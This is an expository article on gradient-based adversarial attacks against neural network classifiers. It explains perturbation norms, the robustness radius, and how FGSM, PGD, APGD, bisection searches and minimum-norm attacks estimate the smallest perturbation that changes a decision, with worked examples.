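# Gradient-based adversarial attacks and the search for the largest perturbation a neural network tolerates

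## What is the largest perturbation a network can tolerate?

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Small changes to the input usually do not change the decision. For example, the network still classifies a slightly darker photograph of a cat as "cat". But certain small changes do flip the decision, and anyone with access to the network can compute them. Researchers call the change a perturbation and the altered input an adversarial example. They commonly measure a network's robustness by how much change it tolerates before its decision flips. Robustness matters wherever inputs may be noisy or malicious, as in malware filters or the cameras of self-driving cars.

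### Scores, gradients and norms

An image enters the network as a list of numbers x, one per pixel (three per pixel for a colour image), usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and its decision is the class with the highest logit. A final step, softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. For example, logits of −1, 2 and 3 become probabilities of about 0.013, 0.265 and 0.721. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the logits alone determine the decision. The logit margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the other logits. If the third class is correct in this example, the margin is 3 − 2 = 1, and any positive margin means a correct decision.

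A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each entry of x, and the perturbed input is x + δ. The input gradient lists how fast an output, such as the margin, changes as each entry of x changes. Training uses a related gradient, taken with respect to the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and follows the input gradient instead. Backpropagation computes both gradients efficiently.

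The first attacks of this kind were published in 2013. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) used gradient descent to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors, some of them small neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial example" and reported hardly visible perturbations that made deep image classifiers fail on every image tested. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a single gradient step is often enough to fool a classifier. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 gave one simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

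"At most 0.25 per pixel" is one way of measuring the size of δ. Such a measure is a norm, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, work with the four that are in common use:

- ℓ0 counts the entries that change (mathematicians do not count it as a true norm).
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

The size of a perturbation can vary greatly with the norm used to measure it, so a tolerance means very little unless its norm is given. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Adding 0.1 to every pixel is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2, 78.4 in ℓ1 and 784 in ℓ0, whereas turning one black pixel (0) white (1) has size 1 in all four. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that the smallest harmful change tends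 to alter every pixel slightly under ℓ∞ and a few pixels by more under ℓ1. The right norm depends on what an attacker can do. For example, a spammer who can swap only so many words before the message stops making sense faces something like an ℓ0 limit.

Most evaluations fix a budget ε, the largest perturbation norm allowed, and report the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. This doesn't measure the largest perturbation the network can tolerate. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, illustrate the problem with two hypothetical classifiers, one that withstands every perturbation up to just below ε on every input and one that withstands none. Both score 0% at budget ε, so telling them apart requires measuring the distance from each input to its nearest adversarial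 example.

### Two meanings of "largest"

The objective g is the network quantity that has to stay high, and the threshold τ is the level it must not fall below. In classification, g is usually the logit margin and τ is zero. For Biggio and colleagues, g was a maliciousness score. Files scoring below zero were classified as legitimate, and the attacker lowered g while staying within a maximum distance of the original file.

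The threshold τ need not be zero. Biggio and colleagues remark that an attack that only just crosses the decision boundary is easy to thwart by moving the boundary a little, so a serious attacker aims well past it. To measure how far an input is from that kind of confident error, one would set τ below zero. With a positive τ, the correct class must lead by a margin. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) shows that, under softmax, one class has at least α times the probability of another exactly when its logit is ahead by at least ln α. Requiring the correct class to be at least twice as probable as any other therefore means setting τ = ln 2, or about 0.69.

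With g and τ in place, "the largest perturbation the network tolerates" can mean two quite different things. One is the robustness radius:

r*(x) = the largest r such that g(x + δ) ≥ τ for **every** δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

The guarantee holds in every direction, so the decision does not change anywhere inside a ball of radius r* around x (a cube, if the norm is ℓ∞). *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) formulates this problem as a maximisation over ε and identifies the answer as the distance from x to the closest decision boundary, the surface where the decision changes.

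The other meaning is the size of the largest output-preserving change:

the largest ‖δ‖ such that g(x + δ) ≥ τ for **some** δ of that size.

One perturbation that leaves the network's decision unchanged is enough to show that the network can tolerate a perturbation of that size, even if many others of the same size, or a tenth of it, would change the decision.

The largest perturbation a network tolerates can be much larger than the smallest one that changes its decision. In their MNIST experiments, Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. Adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 and 0.065 reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either. They also show digits with noise of standard deviation 1, which a person can hardly read, and report 51% accuracy on them. So some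 changes more than ten times the size of the adversarial ones leave the decision intact, even though this noise was not chosen to be harmless. Level set traversal searches for such changes deliberately by moving an input along a surface of constant output.

### Why the largest safe radius equals the smallest harmful change

The definition of r* is hard to use directly because it requires a condition to hold at infinitely many points, but r* is also the answer to a minimisation problem. Suppose g is continuous, as it is for the usual network layers, and g(x) is above τ. A perturbation is harmful if it brings g below τ. Let d be the infimum of the lengths of harmful perturbations, so that none is shorter than d and some have lengths arbitrarily close to d.

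If a radius r is smaller than d, the ball of radius r contains no harmful perturbation, so r is safe. If r is larger than d, the ball contains at least one, so r is unsafe. Radii therefore stop being safe at d, so r* = d.

Continuity settles what happens at the edge. Every point at distance exactly d is a limit of safe points from inside the ball, so g is at least τ there. But harmful perturbations with lengths closing in on d pile up around some point at distance d, and at that point g can be at most τ. Hence g equals τ there: the ball of radius r* touches the decision boundary. (If g dips to exactly τ somewhere nearer and rises again, that point does no harm and does not count. Authors differ on such ties. Hein and Andriushchenko treat a tie between two classes as a changed decision, and *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* treats it as still correct.)

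Searching for the largest safe radius, r*, and searching for the smallest harmful perturbation give the same answer. The second search is convenient because it minimises over a single variable, δ, which a gradient method can adjust. Szegedy and colleagues posed their problem this way, as finding the shortest δ that makes the network output a chosen wrong class while every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1. A network that is unsafe at one radius is also unsafe at every larger radius, so one can close in on r* by testing successive budgets, either with a fixed-budget attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) or with a proof.

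The same exchange does not work for the largest output-preserving change, which is defined from the start as a maximum over individual perturbations. The location of the nearest boundary is almost no help in determining how far one can move in another direction.

r* has many names, perhaps because it has two definitions. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) calls it the maximum safe radius, although its formula is a minimum, the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Conversely, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) starts from the largest ball in which the decision never changes but uses the term minimum adversarial distortion. Siedel and colleagues call it adversarial distance, and *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*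 (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) calls it pointwise robustness. The term critical ε comes from *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues), which lists adversarial radius, adversarial result and maximum perturbation bound as further synonyms. Bosman, Berger and colleagues add that critical ε and minimum adversarial distortion are practically identical in theory but differ in computation. Their search runs over a grid of ε values, which leaves a gap of at least one grid step between the two, and more if the verifier (the program that attempts the proofs) runs out of time or memory.

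The maximum resilience defined by Cheng and colleagues has a similar name but is a property of a whole network, not of one input. It is the largest ℓ1 perturbation that is safe for all inputs the network assigns to a given class with enough confidence. In their experiments, they count an input as misclassified only when two other classes score at least as high as the original one. The restriction to confident inputs is necessary because some inputs lie right next to a boundary, so a radius covering every possible input would shrink to zero. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) likewise considers only inputs whose logit margin exceeds a set level.

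All of these distances are measured to the network's decision boundary, which may differ from the one a person would draw. An unlimited r* would be undesirable, because a large enough change turns an image of a 3 into an image of an 8. Hein and Andriushchenko trained some classifiers so robust that the change needed to flip the decision also changed what the image showed.

### The linear case

For most networks nobody can write r* down as a formula. For a linear objective, g(x) = w·x + b, anyone can. The input gradient is then the same everywhere, namely w, and a perturbation changes the objective by exactly w·δ:

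g(x + δ) = g(x) + w·δ.

How far can w·δ fall if δ has a given size? Hölder's inequality gives the answer: w·δ is never below −‖δ‖ times the dual norm of w. Each norm has its dual. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals. In general ℓp pairs with ℓq where 1/p + 1/q = 1. So g(x + δ) stays at or above τ as long as ‖δ‖ times the dual norm of w is no more than g(x) − τ. For every norm there is also a direction in which the inequality becomes an equality, so no larger radius is safe. Therefore

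r*(x) = (g(x) − τ) / (dual norm of w).

In words, the radius is the height above the threshold divided by the steepest slope.

Take an input with two entries, w = (3, 4), g(x) = 2 and τ = 0.

| Norm of δ | Dual norm of w | Robustness radius | Shortest δ that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−2/7, −2/7) |
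| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |

Each δ in the last column lowers g by exactly 2. The ℓ2 solution points opposite the gradient, the ℓ∞ solution moves both entries by the same amount, and the ℓ1 solution changes only the entry with the larger weight. Setting τ = −1 requires a more confident error, and the ℓ2 radius would then be 3/5 = 0.6.

Goodfellow and colleagues' general explanation for adversarial examples follows from the ℓ∞ row. If w has n entries of average magnitude m, its ℓ1 norm is mn, and a change of ε per pixel can move the output by εmn. This grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays the same, so in an image with many thousands of pixels, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

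In the same example, the largest output-preserving change has no limit. Adding any multiple of (4, −3) to x leaves g at exactly 2, because 3·4 − 4·3 = 0. In practice, the range of allowed pixel values sets a limit. Suppose x = (0.5, 0.5), both entries must stay between 0 and 1, and b = −1.5, so that g(x) is still 2. The allowed inputs form a square, and g is positive at three of its four corners. The largest change that keeps the decision therefore has an ℓ2 length of about 0.71, the distance from the centre to a corner, since no allowed input is farther away. This length depends only on the square, unlike the robustness radius, which is still 0.4 and depends on the network's weights.

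With more than two classes, the linear formula applies to each rival class separately, and the smallest result is the distance to the nearest boundary. For each rival, Hein and Andriushchenko divide the gap between the two scores by the dual norm of the difference between the two weight vectors. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up. For example, a rival that trails by 2 with a dual norm of 5 is at distance 0.4, but one that trails by 3 with a dual norm of 10 is at distance 0.3.

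This is also why a logit margin is not a distance. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes every margin ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary, where the margin is zero. The margin is even less informative about distance in nonlinear networks, because their slope changes from place to place. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin at a point, and an arbitrarily small training loss, while its output changes arbitrarily sharply right next to that point. Dividing the margin by the norm of its gradient at x gives a fair first estimate of the radius if the network is close to linear around x, but in general the estimate may be too high or too low. To get a guarantee, Hein and Andriushchenko replace the slope at x with the steepest slope anywhere in a ball around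 x. If the margin is 2 and the slope never exceeds 10 within a distance of 0.3 from x, no perturbation shorter than 0.2 can change the decision.

### Upper and lower bounds

Weng and colleagues note that checking robustness exactly is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In practice, researchers mostly find lower and upper bounds on r*.

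A successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius. If some δ of norm 0.9 changes the decision, the radius cannot exceed 0.9, regardless of how the attacker found δ. Subtracting a correctly classified picture of a cat from a picture of a dog also gives a perturbation that turns the cat into the dog, but its norm is too large to be a useful bound. The purpose of developing better attacks is to lower the bound. In the linear example, where the radius is 0.4, an attacker who lowers only the second entry crosses the boundary at an ℓ2 length of 0.5, and one who lowers both entries equally crosses it at about 0.404. Both lengths are valid upper bounds.

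A failed attack gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the largest perturbation a network can tolerate. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes that failure at a perturbation budget ε does not mean that ε is safe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists reasons an attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist, including a weak attack and uninformative gradients.

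A lower bound on r* requires a proof that the network tolerates every perturbation up to that size, including those no one has tried. Zero is always a valid lower bound, so the aim is to prove a larger one. In the linear example, proving that the slope is at most 6 would certify a radius of 2/6, or 0.33. Since the attack succeeded at 0.404, r* would then lie between 0.33 and 0.404. Siedel and colleagues paired their attacks with CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound from gradients at randomly sampled points, but they caution that only the upper bound from the attacks is guaranteed.

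People can easily forget whether a measurement is an upper or a lower bound on r*, particularly when comparing two networks. Bastani and colleagues retrained a digit classifier on adversarial examples found with the method of Szegedy and colleagues. The retrained network looked more robust than the original when they measured it with that same method, but not when they used their own, more accurate method. Both methods give upper bounds, so the most likely explanation is that the older method's bounds had become looser while the radii themselves had hardly changed.

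## How can an attack with a fixed budget be used to search for the largest safe budget?

Many widely used attacks take a budget ε and try to minimize the objective using perturbations of norm at most ε. Each run shows whether the attack found a harmful perturbation within that budget. Repeating the run at different budgets gives an estimate of r*, whose accuracy depends mostly on how good the attack is.

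### One gradient step, then many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the network as if it were linear around x. Let L be a loss, a quantity that is high when the network is wrong. The simplest choice is L = −g. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst perturbation of a linear function moves every entry by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

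δ = ε · sign(∇L(x)).

Here ∇L(x) is the input gradient, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. For the linear objective with w = (3, 4) and g(x) = 2, a budget of 0.2 gives δ = (−0.2, −0.2), which lowers g from 2 to 0.6, the lowest value possible within that budget.

FGSM is exact for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deeper network the gradient changes along the step, so FGSM is only approximate, but it still fooled one such network on 89.4% of MNIST digits. You and Lee (2025) point out in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* that a single step of fixed size leaves too much of the ball unexplored.

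Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Start at δ = 0 or at a random point in the ball of radius ε.
2. Take a step of size α: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)).
3. Project δ back onto the ball by clipping every entry to the range from −ε to ε. For images, also clip x + δ to the allowed pixel values.
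4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, and check after each step whether g(x + δ) has fallen below τ.

For an ℓ2 budget, each step moves δ a distance α along the gradient, and the projection shortens δ to length ε if it is longer. An attacker can also restart PGD from several random points and keep the most damaging result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) evaluates networks with 20 steps of size 0.25ε and three random restarts. The steps add up to 5ε, which is enough to cross the ball and then refine the perturbation.

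Taking the sign of the gradient discards information about which pixels matter most. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) compared three attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while holding the total perturbation equal. The sign-based attack needed the most iterations. The discarded information matters less under an ℓ∞ budget, where the linear formula moves every pixel by the full amount anyway.

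### Adaptive steps and the choice of loss

PGD needs a step size, and a bad choice can make a network look more robust than it is. Auto-PGD (APGD), from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, adjusts the step size during the run. Let xₖ be the perturbed input after k steps, P the projection onto the allowed inputs, and η the current step size. Each iteration computes

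z = P(xₖ + η∇L(xₖ)),

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

The first line is an ordinary PGD step (with the sign of the gradient for ℓ∞). The second line adds momentum by carrying over a quarter of the previous move. The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the ball, so the attack first explores widely. At certain checkpoints the algorithm halves η if either of two things has happened:

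- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The algorithm did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving η, it returns to the best point so far and searches from there in smaller steps. A run of 100 iterations has checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Users choose only the number of iterations.

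The result also depends on the loss the attack maximises. This is usually cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Maximising cross-entropy can miss a misclassification that is within the budget. Suppose an attack can reach one point where the correct class has probability 0.40 and two rivals have 0.30 each, and another where the correct class has 0.45 and the rivals have 0.50 and 0.05. Cross-entropy is higher at the first point (0.92 against 0.80), but the network misclassifies the input only at the second.

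Cross-entropy can also leave an attack without a usable gradient. Multiplying logits of −1, 2 and 3 by ten leaves the decision unchanged but raises the third class's probability from 0.72 to 0.99995. With a larger factor, the computer rounds the probability to 1 and the gradient to 0. Croce and Hein found that this had made the input gradients almost entirely zero in a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. PGD was ineffective against the network until they divided its logits by a constant.

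One alternative is the loss of Carlini and Wagner, which is simply −g, the negative of the logit margin. It rises above zero exactly when the decision changes, but it still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

For logits of −1, 2 and 3 with the third class correct, DLR is −1/4, and multiplying all the logits by ten does not change it. Whichever loss is used to guide the search, g still determines whether the attack has succeeded. This matters when τ is not zero, because DLR then has no fixed value at the threshold.

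Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 35 with DLR. With cross-entropy, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best single version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. With DLR, it was 50.47% and 48.53%. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR therefore lowered average accuracy more than switching from PGD to APGD did. In the same paper, they combined two versions of APGD with two other attacks in an ensemble called AutoAttack.

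Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, are less convinced that adaptive steps help. They ran both attacks with cross-entropy on seven CIFAR networks, and PGD with a fixed step reduced accuracy further than APGD on five. On one of those five, accuracy was 45.0% under PGD and 56.5% under APGD. Gaps that large are hard to reconcile with Croce and Hein's averages, so settings or implementation probably explain part of them.

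### Bisection over budgets

Define v(ε) as the lowest objective that any perturbation within the budget can reach:

v(ε) = the minimum of g(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A larger ball contains every perturbation that a smaller one contains, so v(ε) never rises as ε grows. A budget is safe exactly when v(ε) ≥ τ, and r* is the largest safe budget. For the linear objective, v(ε) falls in a straight line from g(x) at a rate equal to the dual norm of w.

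Because v never rises, one can search for r* by bisection. Nobody can compute v exactly for a large network, so in practice an attack stands in for it:

1. Set lo = 0 and find a budget hi at which the attack succeeds, doubling hi if necessary.
2. Run the attack with the budget halfway between lo and hi.
3. If it brings g below τ, lower hi to the norm of the perturbation it found. Otherwise raise lo to the budget just tested.
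4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until hi − lo is small enough, and report hi.

When the attack is APGD, this search is called APGD_min. Each run at least halves the interval, so narrowing it from width W to width t takes at most log₂(W/t) runs, rounded up. Narrowing it from 1 to 0.001 takes at most ten runs, while testing budgets of 0.001, 0.002 and so on could take a thousand. *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack* (2026) uses this comparison to argue for binary search over steadily increasing the budget.

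Ten runs still take a lot of computation, up to 600 gradient calculations for a single input if each run uses 20 steps and three restarts. Doldo and colleagues note that the usual recommendation is at least 1,000 steps per run. They calculate that attacking the ImageNet test set once with 1,000 steps takes as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training on the full training set. A ten-run bisection could take ten times as many.

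Most of this computation goes to attacks that fail. On the 12 defended networks that Doldo and colleagues tested, PGD typically needed two or three steps when it succeeded, but used every step it was allowed when it failed. A bisection has to run many attacks at budgets where none can succeed. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD at such budgets often cycles between the same few points on the surface of the ball. With a fixed step size and no momentum, a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same moves forever, so the program can stop it at once. This saved between 42% and 96% of the steps on ten of the networks and less than 2% on the other two, without changing the measured accuracy. A cycle doesn't prove that the budget is safe, because a different run might still succeed.

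### Why a failed attack is not proof of safety

An attack can never bring the objective below v(ε), but it may stop well above it. An attack that fails may therefore have missed a harmful perturbation.

The bisection treats every failed attack as proof that the budget is safe. If the attack misses an existing adversarial example even once, lo can rise above r*, and the search then never tests a budget below lo. The final hi is still a valid upper bound on r*, but lo is not a guaranteed lower bound. Bosman and colleagues avoid this problem by searching with a verifier instead of an attack. *Robustness-Estimation-Experiments*, an ADA-research project from an overlapping group, uses attacks on MNIST networks to obtain upper bounds.

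A small example shows how badly bisection can go wrong. Take

g(x₁, x₂) = 4 − x₁² − 4x₂²,

with the input at (1, 0), τ = 0 and perturbations measured in ℓ2. The objective at the input is 3, and the decision boundary is an ellipse that crosses the x₁ axis at 2 and −2 and the x₂ axis at 1 and −1.

To lower g, PGD moves in the direction of −∇g = (2x₁, 8x₂). At (1, 0) this direction is (2, 0), so the first step goes along the x₁ axis. The second entry of the gradient is 0 everywhere on that axis, so the attack never leaves it. With budget ε it ends at (1 + ε, 0), where g = 4 − (1 + ε)². At a budget of 0.9, g is 0.39, which is above the threshold, so the bisection records 0.9 as safe.

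It isn't. Write δ = (a, b). The objective is lowest at the edge of the ball, where b² = ε² − a² and therefore

g = 3 − 2a + 3a² − 4ε².

For budgets of at least 1/3, this is smallest at a = 1/3, so v(ε) = 8/3 − 4ε², which reaches zero at ε = √(2/3), or about 0.816. The nearest boundary points are (4/3, ±√5/3), well off the axis. For budgets below 1/3, the worst perturbation does lie on the axis, so testing the attack only at those budgets would never expose the problem.

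Starting the bisection with lo = 0 and hi = 1.5 gives:

| Budget tested | Lowest g the attack reaches | True minimum v(ε) | Bisection records | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.42 | safe | safe |
| 1.125 | −0.52 | −2.40 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 0.9375 | 0.25 | −0.85 | safe | unsafe |
| 1.03125 | −0.13 | −1.59 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 0.984375 | 0.06 | −1.21 | safe | unsafe |

The search converges to 1, about 22% above the true radius. More bisection runs only bring the estimate closer to 1, and more steps per run do not reduce the error.

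A random start keeps PGD from getting stuck on the axis. Off the axis, the second entry of (2x₁, 8x₂) is nonzero, and each step enlarges x₂ by a greater proportion than x₁. Suppose PGD has a budget of 0.9, a step size of 0.225 and a random start at (1.2, 0.1). On the fifth step it reaches about (1.76, 0.48), where g is −0.02, so the perturbation is harmful. With further, smaller steps it would move along the edge of the ball towards (1.33, 0.84), where g is −0.57. Starting points below the axis lead to the mirror image of that point. A random start has zero probability of landing exactly on the axis, the only place where PGD gets stuck. With enough small steps at each budget, bisection then converges to 0.816.

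Real networks are rarely so symmetrical, and the measured benefit of restarts varies. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports higher success rates with three random starts on all four image datasets it tested. Doldo and colleagues randomly restarted PGD whenever it began to cycle, but this never lowered a network's accuracy by more than about 0.3 percentage points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found many separate maxima of the loss, all of similar height. They concluded that other gradient attacks were unlikely to do much better, but acknowledged that PGD might miss isolated, much higher maxima.

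Similar losses do not guarantee an accurate radius, because just beyond r* the true minimum is only slightly below τ, and an attack that falls slightly short of that minimum can fail. Suppose the attack always gets within s of the true minimum. It then succeeds at every budget where v(ε) is below τ − s, so the bisection cannot converge to a budget beyond the point where v falls to τ − s. In the ellipse example, a shortfall of at most 0.1 would limit the estimate to 0.832. For a linear objective, the error is at most s divided by the dual norm of w. But if v stays nearly flat beyond r*, even a slightly weak attack can greatly overestimate the radius.

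Some recent evaluations still sweep budgets without a random start. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which tests classifiers of financial images, runs PGD once per budget, starting from the clean input and taking ten steps of size ε/10. These steps move a pixel to the edge of the ball only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. The resulting accuracies are valid upper bounds on the true robust accuracies, but a stronger attack might lower them.

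### Searching along one direction

A method that takes less computation is to choose one direction and look for the smallest adversarial step along it. The simplest attacks in the software library Foolbox (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) do this. They compute the gradient once at x, then look for the smallest t that makes x + t∇L(x) adversarial, or x + t · sign(∇L(x)) in the FGSM version. After that, each test needs only the network's output, which takes less computation than another gradient.

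For a linear objective, this gives the exact radius if the direction suits the norm. For other objectives, it gives an upper bound that may be loose, since the search tries only one direction. In the ellipse example, the gradient direction gives 1 again. Moving along (0, 1) gives 0.866, which is closer to the true radius even though g does not initially fall in that direction.

Bisection along a line can also miss the smallest harmful step, because the objective along a line, unlike v, can fall below τ and rise again. Suppose the steps between 0.2 and 0.3 are harmful, those between 0.3 and 0.7 are harmless, and those beyond 0.7 are harmful. A bisection between 0 and 1 first tests 0.5, finds it harmless, and converges to 0.7. Testing steps in increasing order would find the crossing at 0.2 if the increments were small enough.

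Because any one attack can fail, Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation from any of them.

A line search can also shrink a perturbation after it has been found. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a method that needs no gradients. It first raises randomly chosen pixel values step by step, then uses binary search on each altered pixel in turn to find the smallest change that still leaves the image misclassified. The result is a local optimum, so a smaller perturbation might be possible with a different set of pixels or a coordinated change to several at once.

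### Siedel and colleagues' distance estimates

In 2024, Siedel and colleagues used a simpler method than bisection. They repeated a single small PGD step, without a restrictive budget, until the predicted class changed, and took the distance from the original image as their estimate. This replaces a series of attacks with one run, but its accuracy depends on the step size. With large steps, the estimates clustered at a few values and were too high. Smaller steps gave smaller distances but took longer, and the researchers settled on step sizes of 0.0003 for ℓ∞ and 0.005 for ℓ2. Small steps do not correct a bad direction. In the ellipse example, a run from (1, 0) would follow the axis all the way to a distance of 1.

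As a safeguard, they ran a second attack on every image and kept the shorter of the two distances. The second attack was HopSkipJump for ℓ∞, Carlini–Wagner for ℓ2 and an elastic-net attack for ℓ1. The simple walk was better on average than HopSkipJump and competitive with Carlini–Wagner, which took about 40 times as long. The second attack was clearly better only for ℓ1.

They tested three CIFAR-10 networks: one with standard training, one with extra training on randomly altered and noisy images, and one with adversarial training, which uses images perturbed by an attack. The table compares the mean distance found by the attacks on 500 images with the mean CLEVER score, a sampled estimate of a lower bound. The last column shows how often the CLEVER score was not a valid lower bound because an attack had succeeded at a smaller distance.

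| Network | Norm | Mean distance found by attacks | Mean CLEVER score | Lower bounds shown to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ℓ∞ | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Standard | ℓ2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | about 15% |
| Noise-trained | ℓ∞ | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |
| Noise-trained | ℓ2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | about 18% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ2 | 1.78 | 0.40 | about 14% |

The attacks failed on 4% of images for the adversarially trained network. Siedel and colleagues assigned each of those images the largest distance found for any other image, so the mean of 1.78 includes some values that are not upper bounds.

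CLEVER did poorly, and the true share of wrong lower bounds may be higher than the last column suggests, since a score can exceed r* and still lie below the distance an attack found. CLEVER's estimate comes out too large if its random samples miss a spot where the slope is steep. Siedel and colleagues suspect that training on random noise made this worse by smoothing the network in the kinds of places that random sampling visits. With more samples, the share of wrong bounds on the standard network under ℓ2 fell from 37% to 15%, but the running time rose from a quarter of an hour to more than 18 hours.

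The attack distances were more useful. On average, the noise-trained network withstood a perturbation about twice as large as the standard network did in all three norms. A conventional test at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) would have largely hidden this difference, because that budget is several times the mean distance for either network. At that budget, the standard network scored 0% and the noise-trained one scored 1.4%.

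## How do attacks find the smallest perturbation that changes the decision?

Bisection runs a complete attack at every budget it tests. A minimum-norm attack searches for the perturbation and its size together, by trying to solve

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to g(x + δ) < τ, with x + δ an allowed input.

Each run gives an upper bound on r* for one input. The distances found for a whole test set also give the accuracy under that attack at every budget ε, because the attack fails on an input exactly when the distance it found is greater than ε. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, consider this a clear advantage over PGD, which needs a new run for each budget.

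Finding the smallest perturbation that changes the decision is harder than attacking within a fixed budget. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains why. A fixed budget limits the size of δ, so an attack can satisfy it by shortening δ. Here the constraint is that the network's decision must change, and nobody has a simple formula for moving a point to the nearest misclassified input. The attacks differ mainly in how they work around the lack of such a formula.

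The differences are easy to see on the ellipse objective g = 4 − x₁² − 4x₂² with τ = 0. The search starts at (1, 0.2), slightly off the axis where PGD got stuck. At this starting point, the objective is 2.84 and the nearest boundary point is about (1.23, 0.79), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.632.

### Penalty methods

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint on the decision with a penalty. Their attack minimises

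c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ)

over all perturbations that keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the network outputs a chosen wrong class. The attack takes its name from L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. They repeated the minimisation for different values of c. Because c multiplies the length here, raising it shortens the perturbation, and the closest adversarial example should come from the largest c that still succeeds. (Szegedy and colleagues describe a search for the smallest c, which only makes sense if c multiplies the loss.) The method would be exact for a convex loss, but the loss of a neural network is generally not convex.

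Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put c on the other term. In its untargeted form, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(g, −κ).

To reach a particular class t, the attack replaces g with the highest of the other logits minus the logit of t. Carlini and Wagner always chose a target. They regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result. The constant κ is usually zero, so the attack can't reduce f any further once the decision changes. Setting κ above zero requires a confident error and is equivalent to setting τ = −κ.

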